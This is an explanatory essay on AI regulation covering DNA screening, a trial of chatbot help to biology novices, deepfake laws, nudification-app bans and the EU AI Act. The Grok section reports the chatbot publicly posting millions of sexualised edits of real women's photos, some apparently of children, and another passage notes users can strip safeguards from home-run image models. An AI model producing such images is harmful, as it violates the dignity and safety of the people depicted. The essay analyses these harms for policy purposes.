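*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. Free software has made compliance cheaper. Any estimate of the benefit is uncertain because it depends on the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares guidance, funding conditions and a universal mandate, the three approaches that Britain, the United States and the EU have taken or proposed.

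Honest customers lose little if the checks are quick, but the burden on officials may be a bigger problem. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that the new American policy would give universities' biosafety officers much more work, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get the money for its part. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their programme faces the same difficulty.

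Attempts to buy dangerous DNA seem to be rare. Twist Bioscience, one of the largest suppliers, told NPR that it had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. However, a company can report only the orders it notices, and screening may deter some people from trying.

### Whether a chatbot can teach laboratory work

To make a weapon, an attacker who has the DNA must still grow cells, assemble genes and notice when something has gone wrong. Critics of non-proliferation count on this work being difficult. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models make it easier.

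The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless one. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

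The main measure of success was completing all three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded at this about six days sooner. For all but one of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without, but those with AI still usually failed before the end. The models often gave people wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

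The main result is less reassuring than it looks because so few participants succeeded. The researchers designed the trial expecting 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

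Those models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which were well over a year old by December 2026. The trial provides no direct evidence about their successors, or about AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and using it more did not bring more success.

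The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help an expert. A trained virologist would notice many of the errors that misled the novices and would ask more precise questions, so the same model might help her much more. She would also be more dangerous even without AI. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, who would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together.

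The result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that practical skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025. If better models lower that barrier, protection will have to depend more on controlling materials, and the weaknesses in DNA screening will matter more.

### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

Sexual deepfakes are fake intimate images of real people. Anyone can now make one with AI from an ordinary photograph, without any controlled material, so lawmakers have concentrated on publication. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a convincing fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in April 2026 in the first conviction under the Act.

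Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to let victims request removal. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking, and that people could use false complaints to silence critics.

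This controls conduct and the platforms that spread its results. The platforms are few enough to supervise, and they do not need to know which model made an image, so the duty works equally well for images from closed and open-weight models. But the victim has to find the image first, and by then classmates or colleagues may have seen it. Anyone who kept a copy can also post it again elsewhere.

### Grok's image tool

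Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025 users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini or less, and that Grok would post the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised ones in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. No procedure that relies on each victim to report each picture could keep up with almost 200 sexualised images a minute.

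X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and on 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act.

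Regulators could act quickly because one company controlled the model, the product and the network where the pictures appeared. The company could change the product for everyone at once, as Anthropic could with Fable 5. No authority had to restrict access to the model's weights or set a limit on computation. But the authorities acted only after the harm had occurred, and a duty to test the image tool before launch might have prevented much of it.

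### A picture made at home

The same tools do little against a person who runs an open-weight image model on his own computer. Many such models fit on a gaming graphics card. He sends no request that a company could block, and he can remove whatever safeguards the model came with. If he never shows the picture to anyone, the victim will not know it exists and will have no platform to ask for its removal.

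Creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, has been a crime in Britain since February 2026. To detect the offence routinely, the authorities would have to search private devices, which few people would accept. The law can still be useful when the police seize a computer for another reason or when a friend reports what he has seen. It also makes clear that creating the image is wrong.

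Most offenders may be easier to influence than a determined stalker, who might install and configure a model at home. South Korean police received 1,202 reports of deepfake sex crimes in 2024 and caught 682 suspects, of whom 548 were teenagers. A fifteen-year-old who uses a free app on impulse might not go to that trouble. The encryption controls also separated casual users from determined ones, but here the separation helps the regulator, because stopping casual users would prevent much of the harm.

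### Banning the tool

"Nudification" apps and websites, which are built to undress people in photographs, are the easiest way for such casual users to make a deepfake. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used existing law on unfair business practices to sue the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By the following summer, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. In Britain, Ofcom fined the operator of another site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check its users' ages. These are small sums for a profitable business, and an operator can reopen under a new name.

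Lawmakers have since moved from punishing the use of these tools to banning the tools themselves. The British government announced a ban in December 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act's prohibited practices. Such a ban is again a control on technology, because it applies to the supplier before anyone has misused the product. It also burdens the maker of a tool instead of the person who harms someone with it, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as a mark of extraordinary intervention.

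Yet the ban is easier to justify than a ban on general-purpose models, because an app sold for undressing strangers has almost no legitimate use. But it is hard to define which tools to ban. If the law defines them by their advertised purpose, a seller can avoid the ban by calling the app a swimwear editor. Covering every tool capable of producing the images would ban most open-weight image models, along with their use in art, advertising and medicine. A duty to take reasonable precautions falls between these two approaches, and a company that runs a service can meet it. A developer that publishes weights can also take precautions, such as removing nude images from the training data, but other people can later retrain the model on such images.

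### The AI Act's high-risk uses

The EU's much larger attempt to regulate use has gone slowly. Besides setting a compute threshold for models, its AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Before selling the system, the company must also assess whether it meets the rules. Employers, banks and public bodies that use the system have duties too, such as monitoring it and telling workers about it.

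The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and these duties were due to apply from August 2026. But the technical standards for companies to follow were late, and several countries had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. EU lawmakers therefore agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If there is no further delay, the rules on hiring will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although the Commission had left them out of its original proposal.

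The number of people affected explains much of the difference. A few dozen companies, at most, make the largest models, and officials could discuss a code of practice with them directly. High-risk uses occur in every sector and in firms with no AI specialists. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. That is modest for a bank but significant for a small supplier with several products. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to regulate AI where people use it, describe fears of a "runaway bureaucracy" as credible in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

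Rules on use can also be oddly broad. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball points out that the AI Act forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had just demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could guess someone's mood through a phone camera. Ball asks whether that makes ChatGPT illegal in European schools, even though a teacher may lawfully infer a pupil's mood from their face.

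### Watching everyone or watching a few

Ball was answering an objection from Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who argues that regulating "use" or "risk" sounds friendlier to business but often covers far more activity than regulating the technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that a government that regulates use has to check what everyone does with everything, which leads to endless paperwork and finally to universal surveillance. If it regulates the technology instead, he says, the laboratory deals with the requirements and its customers are then free to use the technology.

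Ball replies that they confuse two approaches. A government can write separate rules for AI in classrooms, insurance companies and household appliances, as the EU has done, or rely on general laws about conduct. Fraud and murder are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and legislators can amend the law where AI makes new kinds of harm possible. Hammond replies in the comments that he agrees about the EU, but that laws on conduct are still broader than rules for a few laboratories. He adds that such laws are no reason not to use compute to decide which laboratories to supervise.

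An older dispute shows how much the wording of a conduct law matters. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the first draft covered any such information, while the law that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The narrower version did not require anyone to monitor what the public read.

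DNA screening and the Take It Down Act also avoid most of the surveillance that Mowshowitz fears. Suppliers check DNA orders, which few people ever place, and platforms respond to complaints about particular pictures. These intermediaries use information they already have. His objection applies much more strongly to Britain's offence of creating such an image in private, and to the AI Act's paperwork for every employer that uses software to sort job applications.

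A government can control models by regulating a few firms only while no one else can supply the capability. Once the weights are public, a government that wants to stop people from using them has to look for copies on private computers, which raises the same surveillance problem as stopping deepfakes made at home. It can still check DNA orders to prevent biological weapons, and it can pursue people who publish deepfakes, though it will miss many who only make them.
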